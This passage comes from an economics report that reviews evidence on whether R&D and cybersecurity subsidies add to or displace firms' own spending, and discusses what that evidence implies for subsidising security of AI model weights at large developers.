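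A study that counts every firm equally can also report crowding in when the programme as a whole crowds out private spending. Suppose that nine small firms receive $100,000 each with a ratio of 1.5, and one large firm receives $9.1 million with a ratio of 0.5. The average ratio across the ten firms is 1.4, but each public dollar raises total spending by only 59 cents because most of the money went to the large firm.

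### Evidence from agency budgets and defence research

Wallsten used an instrumental variable to study SBIR. He collected data on 513 firms that applied for development awards from 1990 to 1992, including some that were turned down. His instrument was the SBIR budget of the agencies that could give each firm an award. The law requires agencies to spend this money, so a larger budget means more awards whether or not the applicants have become more inventive.

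An ordinary regression showed that firms with more awards later had more employees, but this effect disappeared when Wallsten used the instrument. He could study R&D spending only for the 81 publicly traded firms, because other firms do not have to disclose it. Among them, each award of about $500,000 reduced the firm's own R&D spending by about $530,000, a ratio of −0.06. This is effectively full crowding out, and the clearest such result in the R&D literature.

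The estimate is also imprecise. The uncertainty Wallsten reports implies a 95% confidence interval from about $80,000 to $980,000 of displaced spending per award, or ratios from 0.84 to −0.97. The 81 firms may also have had easier access to money than the rest, which would make substitution more likely. The instrument may also be flawed. Agencies had to set aside a fixed percentage of their outside research budgets for SBIR, so an agency with a large SBIR budget also had a lot of other research money to hand out, which could have influenced the same firms.

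European Union rules direct more R&D support to thinly populated regions. Elias Einiö used this as an instrument, comparing Finnish firms whose chances of a grant differed because of their location. Fornaro (2026) reports in *The impact of R&D policies* that Einiö found crowding in, the opposite result. The two studies need not contradict each other, because an instrument measures the effect only on firms that get a grant because of it, and a company in a remote part of Finland may have fewer other sources of money than one listed on an American stock exchange.

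Military research offers another instrument, because wars and international politics change defence budgets for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's prospects. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used predicted changes in defence R&D to study industries across the rich countries of the OECD, as well as individual French firms. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D.

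The ratio this implies depends on how much private R&D there was to begin with. In an industry with $100 million of public R&D and $200 million of private R&D, another $10 million from the government would bring another $10 million to $12 million from companies, a ratio of 2 to 2.2. If companies had been spending only $20 million, the same percentages would give a ratio of about 1.1. The American think tank ITIF (2021), summarising research on defence R&D in OECD countries over 23 years, reports 52 cents of extra private R&D per dollar in the United States and 10 cents per euro in France, or ratios of 1.52 and 1.10.

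This is strong evidence of crowding in, but it concerns defence research, much of which is done under contract. A contract can signal that the government will later buy the product, so a company may add its own money to win those orders. An ordinary grant carries no such promise, which is why David and colleagues distinguish contracts from grants. The industry-level results also include spillovers between firms, which comparisons of recipients with non-recipients miss.

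### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of this literature reach noticeably different conclusions:

| Survey | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| David and colleagues | 33 results | A third report substitution; no overall estimate |
| Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues | 77 studies | About 60% find that subsidies add to private R&D |
| Dimos and Pugh | 52 studies of firms | No crowding out, no substantial additionality |
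| Fornaro | About 20 years of studies | Subsidies and tax credits raise private R&D |

The 60% figure comes from vote counting, in which each study gets one vote, whether it covers a hundred firms or forty thousand and whether it finds a large effect or a tiny one. If a subsidy has a modest effect, several small studies may each miss it and count as votes against. Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues suggested that the mixed results reflect not only differences in method but also the kind of R&D firms do, whether firms are short of money, how large the subsidies are and how long researchers wait before measuring the effects.

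*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) is a meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each observation is an estimate from an earlier study. It examines how estimates vary with the methods and firms involved, and corrects for publication bias. Researchers and journals prefer striking results, so a small study that happens to find a large effect is more likely to be published than one that finds nothing. After the correction, Dimos and Pugh rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality. If those terms refer to the firm's own money, as they usually do in this literature, the typical ratio is around 1, meaning that the average firm spends the grant on R&D and leaves its own budget about where it was. This is a fairly good outcome for an agency that wants more of an activity, although "no additionality" sounds like a failure.

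Fornaro's review, from August 2026, is the most favourable of the four. It was a project for Business Finland, a government agency that funds company R&D, but its scope and method are more important differences. He covers tax credits and studies of whole economies as well as grants to firms, and he describes the studies one by one without pooling their estimates or correcting for publication bias, which he acknowledges may affect his conclusions. He also reports less favourable results, including a 2026 study of Finland which found that direct R&D subsidies reduced overall welfare because applying for them is costly.

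Tax credits need a different conversion because company R&D already includes the part that the credit pays for. Fornaro cites an estimate that R&D rises by 24 cents for each dollar of tax that governments forgo, so the ratio is 0.24, not 1.24. He counts this study among those showing that tax credits stimulate R&D. It does show that, but it also implies that in the short run most of the public money paid for R&D that firms would have done anyway. Studies of American firms and of small Canadian firms found more than a dollar of extra R&D per dollar forgone.

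An earlier survey that Fornaro summarises found that older studies tended to report crowding out, while newer ones reported that subsidies stimulate private R&D. Newer studies generally have better data and methods, but greater rigour cannot fully explain the trend, because Ugur and Trushin, who compare the surveys, report that methods which account for unrecorded differences between firms give smaller effects than methods which do not. Geography may explain part of it. David and colleagues found substitution in 7 of 12 firm-level results from the United States but only 2 of 7 from other countries, and since the 1990s most of the research has come from outside the United States.

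The evidence makes full crowding out unlikely for the average R&D subsidy, but it gives no good reason to expect a ratio far above 1. Effects vary widely, so a claim about a particular programme needs evidence about the firms that would receive the money.

### What a rise in recorded spending can hide

All these estimates depend on what firms record as R&D. A firm that gets a research subsidy has a reason to relabel ordinary costs, for example by counting a production engineer as a researcher. Its recorded R&D then rises even though the firm does no more research. Chen and co-authors (2021), whose study Fornaro summarises, used regression discontinuity to examine R&D tax incentives in China. They found that the incentives raised private R&D investment but also led firms to relabel a significant amount of other spending as R&D.

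Relabelling existing costs as R&D can inflate estimates even when a study correctly identifies what firms would have reported spending without the subsidy. Suppose a regression discontinuity study correctly finds that a $10 million subsidy raised recorded R&D spending by $10 million. If $4 million of that increase was relabelled costs, the ratio of new spending to subsidy is 0.6 rather than 1.

Even when firms record their R&D spending honestly, it can rise without any increase in research if the money goes into higher pay. Training a scientist takes years, so when the government suddenly funds more research, employers compete for existing scientists. The economist Austan Goolsbee tested this in 1998 with American data on scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. As David and colleagues report, he found that public R&D spending significantly raised their average pay, and he suggested that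 a large part of the money was a windfall for them.

Suppose that an industry employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each, and a $20 million subsidy leaves companies' own spending unchanged. Total spending rises from $200 million to $220 million, so the ratio is 1. But if no more researchers are available, the same 1,000 people earn $220,000 each for the same amount of work. Companies that received no subsidy have to match the higher salaries, and those with a fixed budget will employ fewer people. Goolsbee argued that government funding crowds out private research in this way. David and colleagues' survey deals mainly with spending in dollars, so its ratios may overstate the extra research that took place.

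Two studies in Fornaro's review give more detail. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) found that subsidies in OECD countries raised R&D spending substantially but the number of R&D workers by less, which is consistent with higher pay. Howell and Brown (2023) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and found that pay rose for existing employees, especially those who had been there longest. They concluded that these workers had earlier accepted less than their work was worth because the firm was short of money. In that case, the extra pay partly made up for past underpayment, though it may still have helped the firm keep its staff. Over several years, higher pay could also attract more people into the field, so the loss to higher pay should be greatest when a programme grows quickly.

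### How far the results carry over to security

None of these studies measured security spending, so applying their findings to it requires inference. The selection problem applies most directly. Giving grants to the most threatened organisations instead of those with the best plans does not solve it, because a firm that has just been attacked will probably raise its security budget with or without a grant. Comparing that firm with less threatened ones would attribute the whole increase to the subsidy.

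Relabelling may be easier in security than in R&D. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* sets out what counts as R&D, and the French survey used its definitions. No definition of security spending seems to have the same standing. New servers, a better staff directory or a rebuilt entrance can make an organisation safer while also serving another purpose. Few people know how to defend a network against a foreign intelligence service, and training more of them takes time, so a large and sudden subsidy could also raise their salaries more than it improves security.

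The reasons for crowding in carry over less well. In a summary for a blog of the London School of Economics, Moretti and his co-authors name three conditions under which it may occur, and LSE readers can compare each with security:

| Condition for crowding in | Does it apply to security? |
|---|---|
| Large fixed costs, part of which the government covers | Often, as with a secure facility or a testing laboratory |
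| Knowledge that spreads to other firms | Sometimes, as with a new defensive technique, but not with a fence or a guard |
| Firms that cannot borrow enough | Depends on the recipient |

R&D and security also produce different kinds of returns. Successful research produces something to sell, and one discovery can make the next project more profitable. David and colleagues describe a study of the American drug industry in which publicly funded basic research raised companies' own R&D six to eight years later. Security mostly prevents losses. Once a subsidised measure has made a theft less likely, the next measure can prevent less, so the owner has a reason to spend less. But when a defence achieves little until it is complete, subsidising one part can make the others worth buying.

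A research grant may also impress investors, who take it as a sign that experts believe in the project. A security grant may be less welcome because it can suggest that the recipient faces a serious threat, and some recipients will prefer to keep it quiet. Defence contracts raise private R&D partly because companies expect the government to buy the results. A security subsidy would have a similar effect only if good security helped the firm win business, for example because the government refused to buy from suppliers without it.

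Firms also buy some security because regulators, insurers or large customers require it, whereas few firms are required to do research. A subsidy for a required measure pays for something the firm would have had to buy anyway, so the ratio for that part of the budget should be close to 0.

Researchers who doubt the spending figures for R&D can look at patents, new products and productivity. These measures are imperfect, but they can show that a large rise in spending produced little. One study of European grants to small and medium-sized firms in Fornaro's review found about 0.76 extra patents per million euros. Security has no similar record of results, so an evaluator would have to inspect the defences to find out whether the extra spending came from relabelling or higher pay.

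## Do large, well-financed firms respond less than small ones?

Ugur and Trushin report that about 40% to 45% of the estimates in surveys of research on R&D subsidies show either no additionality or crowding out. Differences in the recipients' size and wealth may partly explain why the results vary. Theory predicts that lump-sum subsidies add less at rich firms. Ugur and Trushin's own British results fit that prediction, but their method could not account for unrecorded differences between firms. A Czech programme allows a cleaner test.

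### The Czech ALFA programme

From 2011 to 2018 the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic ran ALFA, a programme that paid out 9.3 billion crowns (about €340 million) for applied research. Companies led most projects, with a research organisation as a partner. ALFA paid a share of each project's cost, up to a limit that ranged from 45% to 80% for small firms and from 25% to 65% for large ones. Three or four evaluators scored each proposal out of 100. The agency funded proposals in order of their average score until the money ran out, and the cutoff rose from 71 points in the first round to 85 in the fourth.

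Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, used this cutoff for a regression discontinuity study. Earlier studies of this kind had no data on R&D spending, but Bajgar and Srholec linked the agency's scores, including those of rejected proposals, to the official Czech survey of company R&D.

Their earlier report on the programme, *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2023), explains the design. They compared proposals within five points of the cutoff in the largest of ALFA's three parts, and analysed firms with up to 250 employees separately from larger ones. They dropped the second of the four rounds because the number of proposals changed abruptly at the cutoff, which can happen when someone adjusts scores. In the other rounds, firms on the two sides of the cutoff looked alike before the grants.

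In the published article, each crown of subsidy to a smaller firm came with about 2.3 crowns of additional R&D spending. The 2023 report uses "R&D expenditure" for spending from all sources, including the subsidy. By that definition, the additionality ratio is 2.3, and each public crown brought in 1.3 crowns of private money. If the figure left out the subsidy, the ratio would be 3.3. The subsidies did not raise R&D spending at large firms, where Bajgar and Srholec found evidence that public money crowded out private money.

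The 2023 report breaks down the changes during the subsidised projects. The percentages below are approximate because they come from estimates in logarithms:

| R&D spending | Firms with up to 250 employees | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +62% | −15% (not significant) |
| Privately funded | +112% | −28% |
| Publicly funded | +42% (weakly significant) | +70% |
| Wages, materials and other running costs | +36% | −27% |
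| Buildings and equipment | no change | +290% |

Larger firms seem to have replaced private money with public money and shifted spending from running costs to equipment. Most of these changes faded after the projects ended.

The figures for large firms are not very informative because the grants were small relative to the firms' R&D spending. The average grant to a large firm was 3.7 million crowns over three or four years, or about 1 million a year. The median large recipient spent 26.7 million crowns on R&D, so a ratio of 1 would have raised its spending by only 4%. The 2023 estimate is consistent with anything from a 35% fall in total spending to a 12% rise, so it cannot distinguish full crowding out from a ratio of 1, or even from a ratio of 3.

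The estimated fall in private funding is statistically significant but too large to take literally. At the median large firm, a 28% fall would be more than 7 million crowns, about seven times the yearly grant. Bajgar and Srholec advise caution about their estimates for large firms, where they say such a subsidy often amounts to "a mere accounting operation". The percentages for smaller firms have a similar problem. A 62% rise at the median smaller firm would be more than four times the average yearly grant, which is one reason to prefer the published ratio of 2.3.

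Smaller firms kept spending more on R&D after their projects ended. The published article suggests that further subsidies from the same agency may explain this. If so, those subsidies paid for part of the lasting effect, and dividing that effect by the first grant alone would overstate the extra R&D per unit of subsidy.

The two versions differ on whether the extra research brought results. In the 2023 report, Bajgar and Srholec found no significant effect on patents, employment, sales or productivity at firms of any size. In the published article, which deserves more weight, smaller firms' sales rose in the short term, but patents, employment and longer-term sales and productivity did not. The method could easily have missed a real benefit. By the 2023 report's calculation, sales at the median smaller firm would have had to rise by about 24 million crowns a year for the effect to be detectable,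 and the average firm received about 1 million a year.

### Two answers from Israel

*Do R&D subsidies stimulate or displace private R&D?* (Lach, 2002) found an even wider gap between small and large manufacturers in Israel. At small firms, one shekel of subsidy led to 11 more shekels of the firm's own R&D spending, a ratio of 12. At large firms, the effect on own spending was negative but not statistically significant. Because large firms received most of the money, the average subsidised shekel added only 0.23 shekels to firms' own spending, a ratio of 1.23, which was also not significant.

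The ratio of 12 is hard to believe. Lach (2000), a working paper with the same title, reports that subsidies covered 30% to 35% of R&D spending at subsidised firms with up to 100 employees. A typical small firm therefore spent about two shekels of its own for each shekel of subsidy. A shekel of subsidy cannot have caused such a firm to spend 11 more of its own, unless most of the increase came in later years.

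In the working paper, Lach also reached a different conclusion about size. He used survey data on roughly 160 to 200 manufacturers a year from 1990 to 1995. The law required the ministry to fund every eligible project without ranking them, so he could not compare firms just above and below a cutoff. Instead, he followed firms' spending over time and estimated that a 10% larger subsidy raised a firm's own R&D by 2.2% in the long run. He could not reject the hypothesis that small and large firms responded equally in percentage terms.

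If large and small firms raise their own R&D spending by the same percentage, each subsidy dollar adds more where the subsidy is small relative to that spending. For the average subsidised firm, the subsidy equalled 54% of its own R&D spending, so an extra dollar of subsidy added 41 cents of the firm's own spending, a ratio of 1.41. At firms with more than 300 employees, the subsidy equalled only 38%, so an extra dollar added 58 cents, a ratio of 1.58. By this measure, large firms responded more than small ones.

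The 2002 article went through peer review, but the change of sign shows how much the answer depends on the statistical model. The effect is hard to estimate partly because few firms went from no subsidy to having one. The working paper's comparisons include only 43 such cases in five years, two of them in 1992.

In one of Lach's estimates, a new subsidy reduced a firm's own R&D by about 30% in the first year, but the firm made up the difference the next year. Lach suggests firms spent the public money first, while the project was starting slowly. An evaluation covering only the first year would have found crowding out.

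### Energy start-ups and British factories

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied small American firms that applied to the Department of Energy for SBIR grants. The department ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare winners with firms that narrowly missed an award. An early-stage award, worth $150,000 in recent years, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the chance rose from 10% to 19%. A review by the US National Academies adds that winners' patents, weighted by citations from later patents, rose by at least 30%.

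The effects were stronger at firms that had more trouble raising money, which shows that access to finance makes a difference among firms of broadly similar size. Howell did not observe R&D spending, so her results do not give an additionality ratio. They also cannot show how large firms respond, because only small ones can apply.

*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) examines British subsidies for investment in disadvantaged areas. European rules set which areas qualify and the maximum subsidy. Changes in those rules altered the subsidy available to firms for reasons largely unrelated to their own plans, so Criscuolo and colleagues used them as an instrument. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%.

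The whole increase in jobs and investment came from small firms. Large companies accepted the subsidies without increasing their activity. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo and colleagues found no effect at firms above a size threshold such as 150 employees. These results do not convert directly to the additionality ratio because they concern jobs and investment, but a subsidy that leaves a firm's investment unchanged has a ratio of 0.

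The scheme's rules should have discouraged this. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, firms had to pay 65% of a project's cost themselves and show beforehand how it would create jobs. Large firms could evidently meet both conditions without doing more than they would have done anyway, since a firm that already plans to pay for a whole project loses nothing by promising to pay 65% of it.

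### Why smaller firms might respond more

Bajgar and Srholec give three reasons to expect larger effects at small firms. Small firms have more trouble financing R&D. Large firms run many projects at once, so they can submit one that they would carry out anyway. A grant may also certify a little-known firm's quality to investors, which a large firm does not need.

The evidence is strongest for the role of finance. Bajgar and Srholec concluded in the published article that financing constraints played an important part in the gap between small and large firms, and Howell's results point the same way. Wallsten's imprecise estimate of full crowding out came from firms that were small by SBIR's rules but listed on the stock market, which suggests that a small firm with good access to capital can behave like a large one.

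A shortage of money cannot by itself explain the Czech ratio of 2.3, because a firm that already spends all the money it can raise has none left to add to a grant. The grants may also have covered the remaining cost of projects that could not be scaled down, or helped firms attract outside investors, as in Howell's study.

The choice of projects also matters. Suppose a large firm has nine projects that cost $10 million each and are worth doing without a subsidy. The government offers to pay half the cost of one project. The firm submits the most impressive one and receives $5 million, but its total R&D spending stays at $90 million, so the ratio of added spending to subsidy is 0. A small firm with only one project, which it cannot afford without help, can submit only that project.

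Lach points out that the result also depends on what the large firm does with the $5 million it no longer needs. Suppose it has a tenth project that costs $5 million. If the project was worthwhile but the firm lacked the cash, the freed money pays for it and the ratio rises to 1. If the firm had plenty of cash but rejected the project because it was not worth $5 million, it will still reject it, and the money will go to shareholders or to other activities, such as marketing or production. Additionality should therefore be lowest at firms with many projects to choose from and enough money to carry out all the good ones.

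None of these studies had data on a firm's full list of projects, so the evidence that large firms submit projects they would carry out anyway is indirect. The British result and the temporary surge in equipment purchases at large Czech firms both fit this explanation. Bajgar and Srholec suggest that the Czech firms may have used the grants to meet their equipment needs and then cut back once the projects ended.

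The case for certification is weaker. Howell concluded that it probably does not explain her results. The second-stage awards she studied, which firms receive only after a further application, had no effect on venture capital, which would be odd if investors were responding to official approval. The money itself seems to have mattered more, perhaps because it paid for an early demonstration that the technology worked. In the Czech programme, a first grant may have improved a firm's standing with the funding agency, since further grants came from the same agency, but that would bring in public money rather than private investment.

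### Large recipients that did respond

Some evidence suggests that large firms may not respond less. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen found that government-funded defence research increased private R&D, although large contractors receive much of the defence money. However, part of their evidence covers whole industries, so some of the increase may have come from smaller suppliers or competitors. Defence contracts, unlike grants, also offer the prospect of later orders.

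The few French firms with the largest subsidies in Marino and colleagues' study also spent more of their own money. These are too few firms to settle the question, but a large grant could plausibly change a decision that a small one would not, especially when a project cannot be done in part. The Czech grants averaged about €150,000 at large firms, which is too small to test this.

Subsidizing large firms can also be a good use of public money even when their ratio is low. Suppose $10 million for large firms adds $4 million of R&D, and each added dollar benefits outsiders by $3. The same sum for small firms adds $15 million, but each added dollar benefits outsiders by only 50 cents. Outsiders gain $12 million from the subsidy to large firms and $7.5 million from the subsidy to small ones. Bajgar and Srholec stress that their method cannot detect such benefits to other firms. In security,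 a theft could likewise harm outsiders much more when the victim is a leading company.

### From 250 employees to a leading AI developer

These studies count fairly small firms as "large". The Czech threshold was 250 employees, Lach's was 300, and Criscuolo and colleagues gave 150 as an example. The average large recipient in the Czech programme had sales of about €130 million a year and spent about €3 million on R&D. Training GPT-4 alone reportedly cost $78 million, roughly twenty times that R&D budget.

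If large firms respond less because they have access to finance and a choice of projects, the pattern should extend to a company that can raise billions of dollars. Subsidizing security work that such a company already plans to do would probably produce a ratio of added spending to subsidy near 0. This extrapolates well beyond the firms that anyone has studied, and the evidence is about R&D rather than security.

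The size of the grant relative to the relevant budget may matter more than the size of the company. In the Czech programme, a large firm's yearly grant equalled about 4% of the median R&D budget, so the firm could easily offset it by shifting its own money elsewhere. A subsidy for protecting model weights could be tiny next to a developer's total spending but larger than its planned security spending. If the developer must spend the whole subsidy on security, at least the amount above its planned spending is additional. An official would need to know the planned security budget to predict the ratio, and the company's revenue or headcount would be a poor substitute.

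A rich company may also prefer to spend the money a grant frees up on something other than extra security. If a developer values another dollar of computing power more than another dollar of protection, a grant for protection it already planned will in effect pay for computing. More money from investors would not necessarily change this.

Averages are also less useful when a programme has few recipients. Lach noted that some 25 to 30 firms received most of Israel's R&D subsidies, so the programme's success depended on them. A subsidy for the leading AI developers would depend on even fewer. One company's decision to build an extra secure facility, or to use the subsidy for one it had already planned, could determine the ratio for the entire programme.

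Bajgar and Srholec recommend moving R&D support from large firms to small ones, especially young ones. A security agency can't easily follow that advice, because the model weights it most wants to protect may belong to the richest developers. It would have to attach conditions that make these firms do more on security than they would have done without the subsidy, and the British scheme shows that requiring a large co-payment is not enough.

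## Have security grants to firms and nonprofits made them do more?

Economic theory and research on R&D subsidies both suggest that grants add most at small firms that are short of money. Finland, the Netherlands and Ireland have given cybersecurity grants to such firms and evaluated the grants. Most Finnish recipients said they would have done less without the money. But the Finnish and Irish evaluators did not estimate what recipients would have done without the grants, and the Dutch findings include no figures, so none of this evidence directly gives an additionality ratio.

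### What Finnish recipients said they would have done

In 2023 and 2024, the Finnish communications agency Traficom gave €2 million to 50 small and medium-sized firms to adopt advanced security technology. The grants averaged about €40,000, and firms had to pay at least 25% of a project's cost themselves. Traficom received 187 applications, scored the eligible ones and funded those with the highest scores.

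Traficom then hired the consultancy 4FRONT to evaluate the grants. Uitto, Halme and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Coordination Centre*, surveyed all 50 recipients and got 44 replies. They asked to what extent the firms would have carried out the project's actions without support:

- 28% said not at all or barely.
- 65% said to some extent, meaning that they would have taken some of the actions or worked on a smaller scale.
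- 5% said to a large extent.
- 2% said completely or almost completely.

Uitto and colleagues combined the first two groups and reported that 93% would have done none or only part of the work. The same answers show that 72% would have done at least some of it anyway.

The firms also said that the grants had sped up their work, 73% by a year or more and the other 27% by six to twelve months. These include firms that said they would otherwise have done little or nothing, so some of those firms may have meant that they would have acted later. If so, a longer evaluation would find a smaller effect.

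Uitto and colleagues acknowledged that their data could indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, and that they could not do a counterfactual analysis. The slides summarising the evaluation, Traficom's *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Coordination Centre* (2025), nevertheless call the additionality "clear".

The evaluators also asked which security measures the firms had used before and after the grant. Before it, recipients lagged behind the average for Finnish firms in similar industries, especially in monitoring their systems for suspicious activity and testing their security. Afterwards they were ahead of that average. This is better evidence than an opinion about the grant, but it still relies on what firms reported. Like a comparison with last year's budget, it also doesn't show what they would have done without the grant. Firms that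 apply for a security grant may already be planning to improve, and these firms had a new reason to do so because the European Union's NIS2 directive was about to impose security requirements on thousands of companies.

Some of the evaluation's other figures fit poorly with the claim of clear additionality. Traficom credits the grants with about €0.9 million of additional demand for IT services, but the projects bought only €971,000 of services in total. Traficom is therefore counting nearly all of those purchases as additional, although most firms said they would have done some of the work anyway. The evaluators also suggested that grants of about €20,000 could be equally effective, which would mean that about half of the average grant achieved nothing extra.

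Salaries made up €1.38 million of the €2.53 million of costs in the project reports. A firm that assigns an existing employee to a subsidised project can report a real cost without spending more on wages. The employee may still do more security work than before, but only by spending less time on other tasks.

### Finland's earlier voucher scheme

Traficom also ran a larger scheme, the information security voucher, from December 2022 to the end of 2024. It gave €6 million to 313 companies in sectors such as energy, food supply and finance, where a breach could disrupt society. Small and medium-sized firms could get up to €15,000 without paying anything. Companies of any size could get up to €100,000 for work such as testing their defences against a simulated attack, but they had to pay at least 30% of the cost. Traficom funded eligible applications in the order they arrived.

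Uitto, Halme and colleagues (2026), in *Tietoturvan kehittämisen tuen arviointi*, asked these recipients a very similar question and got 114 replies, a response rate of 36%. The answers from the two schemes look much alike:

| How much would have happened without support? | Advanced technology grants | Vouchers up to €15,000 | Vouchers up to €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or hardly any | 28% | 20% | 9% |
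| Some | 65% | 71% | 75% |
| Most | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| All or nearly all | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Uitto and colleagues concluded that the larger vouchers had less additionality, because 16% of those recipients would have done all or most of the work anyway, compared with 9% of recipients of the smaller ones. This is consistent with the evidence that large firms respond less to subsidies, but adds very little to that evidence, because only about a dozen recipients of the larger vouchers replied and the 16% represents two companies. If the true share were 9% in both groups, a sample of 12 would include at least two such companies about 29% of the time.

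The evaluation's abstract also misreports the 16% as a share of the measures, when it is a share of the respondents. Most of the remaining companies said they would have done some of the work without the voucher, so the figure does not mean that the other 84% of the work was additional.

According to the same abstract, the vouchers "leveraged" at least €3.3 million of the companies' own money, but the companies might have spent some or all of that anyway. If they would otherwise have spent nothing on these projects, all €3.3 million was new private money and the additionality ratio was about 1.6. If they would have spent the €3.3 million anyway, the ratio was 1. If they would have paid for the projects in full without the vouchers, the ratio was 0.

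Interviews by Uitto and colleagues suggest that some companies had strong reasons to act without a subsidy. Companies said their customers had become so aware of security that they would struggle to stay in the market without the improvements. For many companies, the law would also soon require some of the work. Finland's NIS2 obligations took effect in April 2025, a few months after the scheme ended, and the evaluators describe the voucher as a way to help smaller firms prepare. A voucher that leads a firm to comply a year early has some value, but it doesn't pay for a permanent increase in security.

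The way Traficom handed out the money may also have favoured companies that needed little persuasion to spend on security. Applications added up to the whole budget before the agency could hold its planned information sessions, and news of the scheme spread mainly through the media and industry networks. Companies that already followed cybersecurity closely were therefore more likely to apply in time. Traficom later recovered about €430,000 from 68 companies, some of which had claimed for ineligible costs. From its checks, the agency could tell whether a cost was eligible, but not whether the company would have paid it anyway.

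### How self-reports can mislead

Recipients have an incentive to say that a grant was decisive. Many firms in the first Finnish survey wanted further rounds of funding, and the agency that funded them had commissioned the survey. A firm that admits it would have done the work anyway weakens the case for the next round. It may also have argued in its application that the project needed public money, and contradicting that a year later would be awkward.

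Even an honest survey answer can be wrong, because the person who gives it may run the firm's computer systems and not know whether the directors would have approved the spending unsubsidised. The error can go in either direction. For example, a security manager may believe that a project was about to go ahead when the directors would have postponed it again.

The Finnish question also concerned the subsidised project rather than the firm's whole security budget. Suppose a firm uses a €40,000 grant and €10,000 of its own money to buy a monitoring system that it would not otherwise have bought. It also cancels €20,000 of staff training, both to find the €10,000 and because it now feels safer. The firm can truthfully say that the project would not have happened without support, but its total security spending rises by only €30,000, so the ratio is 0.75 rather than 1.25.

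Uitto and colleagues surveyed only recipients, leaving out the firms behind the 137 unsuccessful applications for the advanced technology grants. Those firms could best show what happens without a grant. The recipients' claims would be less believable if many of them had gone ahead at their own expense and more believable if few had, although the rejected projects may also have been worse. The voucher scheme allowed a comparison less affected by project quality, because Traficom did not score those applications. Eligible firms that applied just before the money ran out may have been fairly similar to those that applied just after.

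A modest bias would change the conclusion considerably. Suppose that the firms in the first Finnish survey that answered "to some extent" would have done a quarter of the work without a grant, and those that answered "to a large extent" would have done three quarters. If all the projects were the same size, 78% of the work was additional. If the grants also paid 75% of the cost and firms did not change the rest of their security budgets, each €75 of public money bought €78 of extra work, a ratio of 1.04.

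Now suppose that every firm overstated the grant's importance by one step on the scale. Firms that said they would have done nothing would really have done a quarter of the work, those that said "to some extent" would have done three quarters, and the rest would have done everything. Only 37% of the work was then additional:

| Firms that overstated by one step | Additional share of the work | Additionality ratio |
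|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 1.04 |
| Half of each group | 58% | 0.77 |
| All | 37% | 0.50 |

The 93% figure could therefore come from a grant that left firms' own spending roughly unchanged or from one that mostly crowded it out. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The wording of the answers is also vague. Even with no exaggeration, the ratio would fall from 1.04 to 0.82 if "to some extent" meant half of the work rather than a quarter.

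Schemes with similar shares of additional work can also differ in how much extra work each public euro produces. Under the original assumptions, 75% of the work paid for by the smaller Finnish vouchers was additional, almost the same share as for the advanced technology grants. But where a voucher covered the whole cost, each public euro bought only 75 cents of extra work, because the firm contributed no money of its own.

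### Dutch grants that ran out quickly

In October 2023 the Dutch government began testing a much smaller subsidy, "Mijn Cyberweerbare Zaak" ("My Cyber-Resilient Business"), which paid half the cost of basic security measures, up to €1,250, for firms with up to 50 employees. The Digital Trust Center (2024), the government body behind the pilot, wanted to find out whether removing a financial obstacle would get small firms to act. Within three weeks, firms had applied for more than the €300,000 budget.

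This demand does not show that the subsidy changed what firms did, because a firm that was going to buy security software anyway would also want half its money back. Such firms may apply first, since they have already chosen a product.

The government evaluated the pilot before deciding whether to repeat it. A ministry announcement, published in Vakblad Voedingsindustrie as *'Mijn Cyberweerbare Zaak' Grant Reopens for SMEs* (2024), reported that financial incentives led companies to take measures more quickly. The announcement did not include the size of this effect, the number of companies that would have acted anyway or the evaluators' method. The government reopened the scheme in 2024 with €1 million, and the trade publication Security Management reported that the money ran out within four months.

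The Dutch scheme was more likely than most to reach firms with no private spending to crowd out. HSD Foundation's *New €1 Million Subsidy by RVO to Support Small Businesses* (2025) reports that one third of small businesses take no security measures. But the subsidy also covered measures that most firms seem to have already. Among nearly 10,000 entrepreneurs who completed a government security check, 76% used antivirus software and 74% made backups. Subsidizing these measures is more likely to replace private spending than subsidizing measures that few firms have adopted.

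The application process may have made this problem worse. In 2024, firms had to buy the product first and then apply with the invoice, and the agency handed out money first come, first served, so a buyer could not be sure any would be left.

Suppose a security package costs €2,000 and is worth €1,400 to the owner of a small firm. The owner would buy it with a guaranteed subsidy of €1,000. But if there is only a 50% chance of getting the subsidy, the expected price is €1,500 and the owner does not buy. Another owner, who values the same package at €2,500, buys it regardless and applies afterwards. The uncertainty therefore discourages the owner whose decision the subsidy could have changed, but not the one who would have bought anyway. This effect matters most when the budget is nearly exhausted, and firms that applied early in 2024 probably faced little risk of missing out.

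A second Dutch scheme supported partnerships that shared cybersecurity information and advice, rather than individual firms. It ran from 2018 to 2024 and funded 42 partnerships, according to Security Management. The research firm Dialogic evaluated it using documents, data, interviews and a survey. In *Evaluation subsidy scheme Strengthening Cyber Resilience* (2025), Dialogic judged the scheme generally effective but found its effect hard to quantify, because the government had not required monitoring, set clear performance indicators or assessed the scheme's impact. The partnerships apparently did more to raise awareness and strengthen existing networks than to create new ones.

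Later evaluators had no record of what firms did before the scheme began, so they had to rely heavily on documents and participants' recollections. Better records would have let them compare changes at participating firms with changes elsewhere, though records alone would not have shown what participating firms would have done without the scheme.

### Irish grants for reviews and repairs

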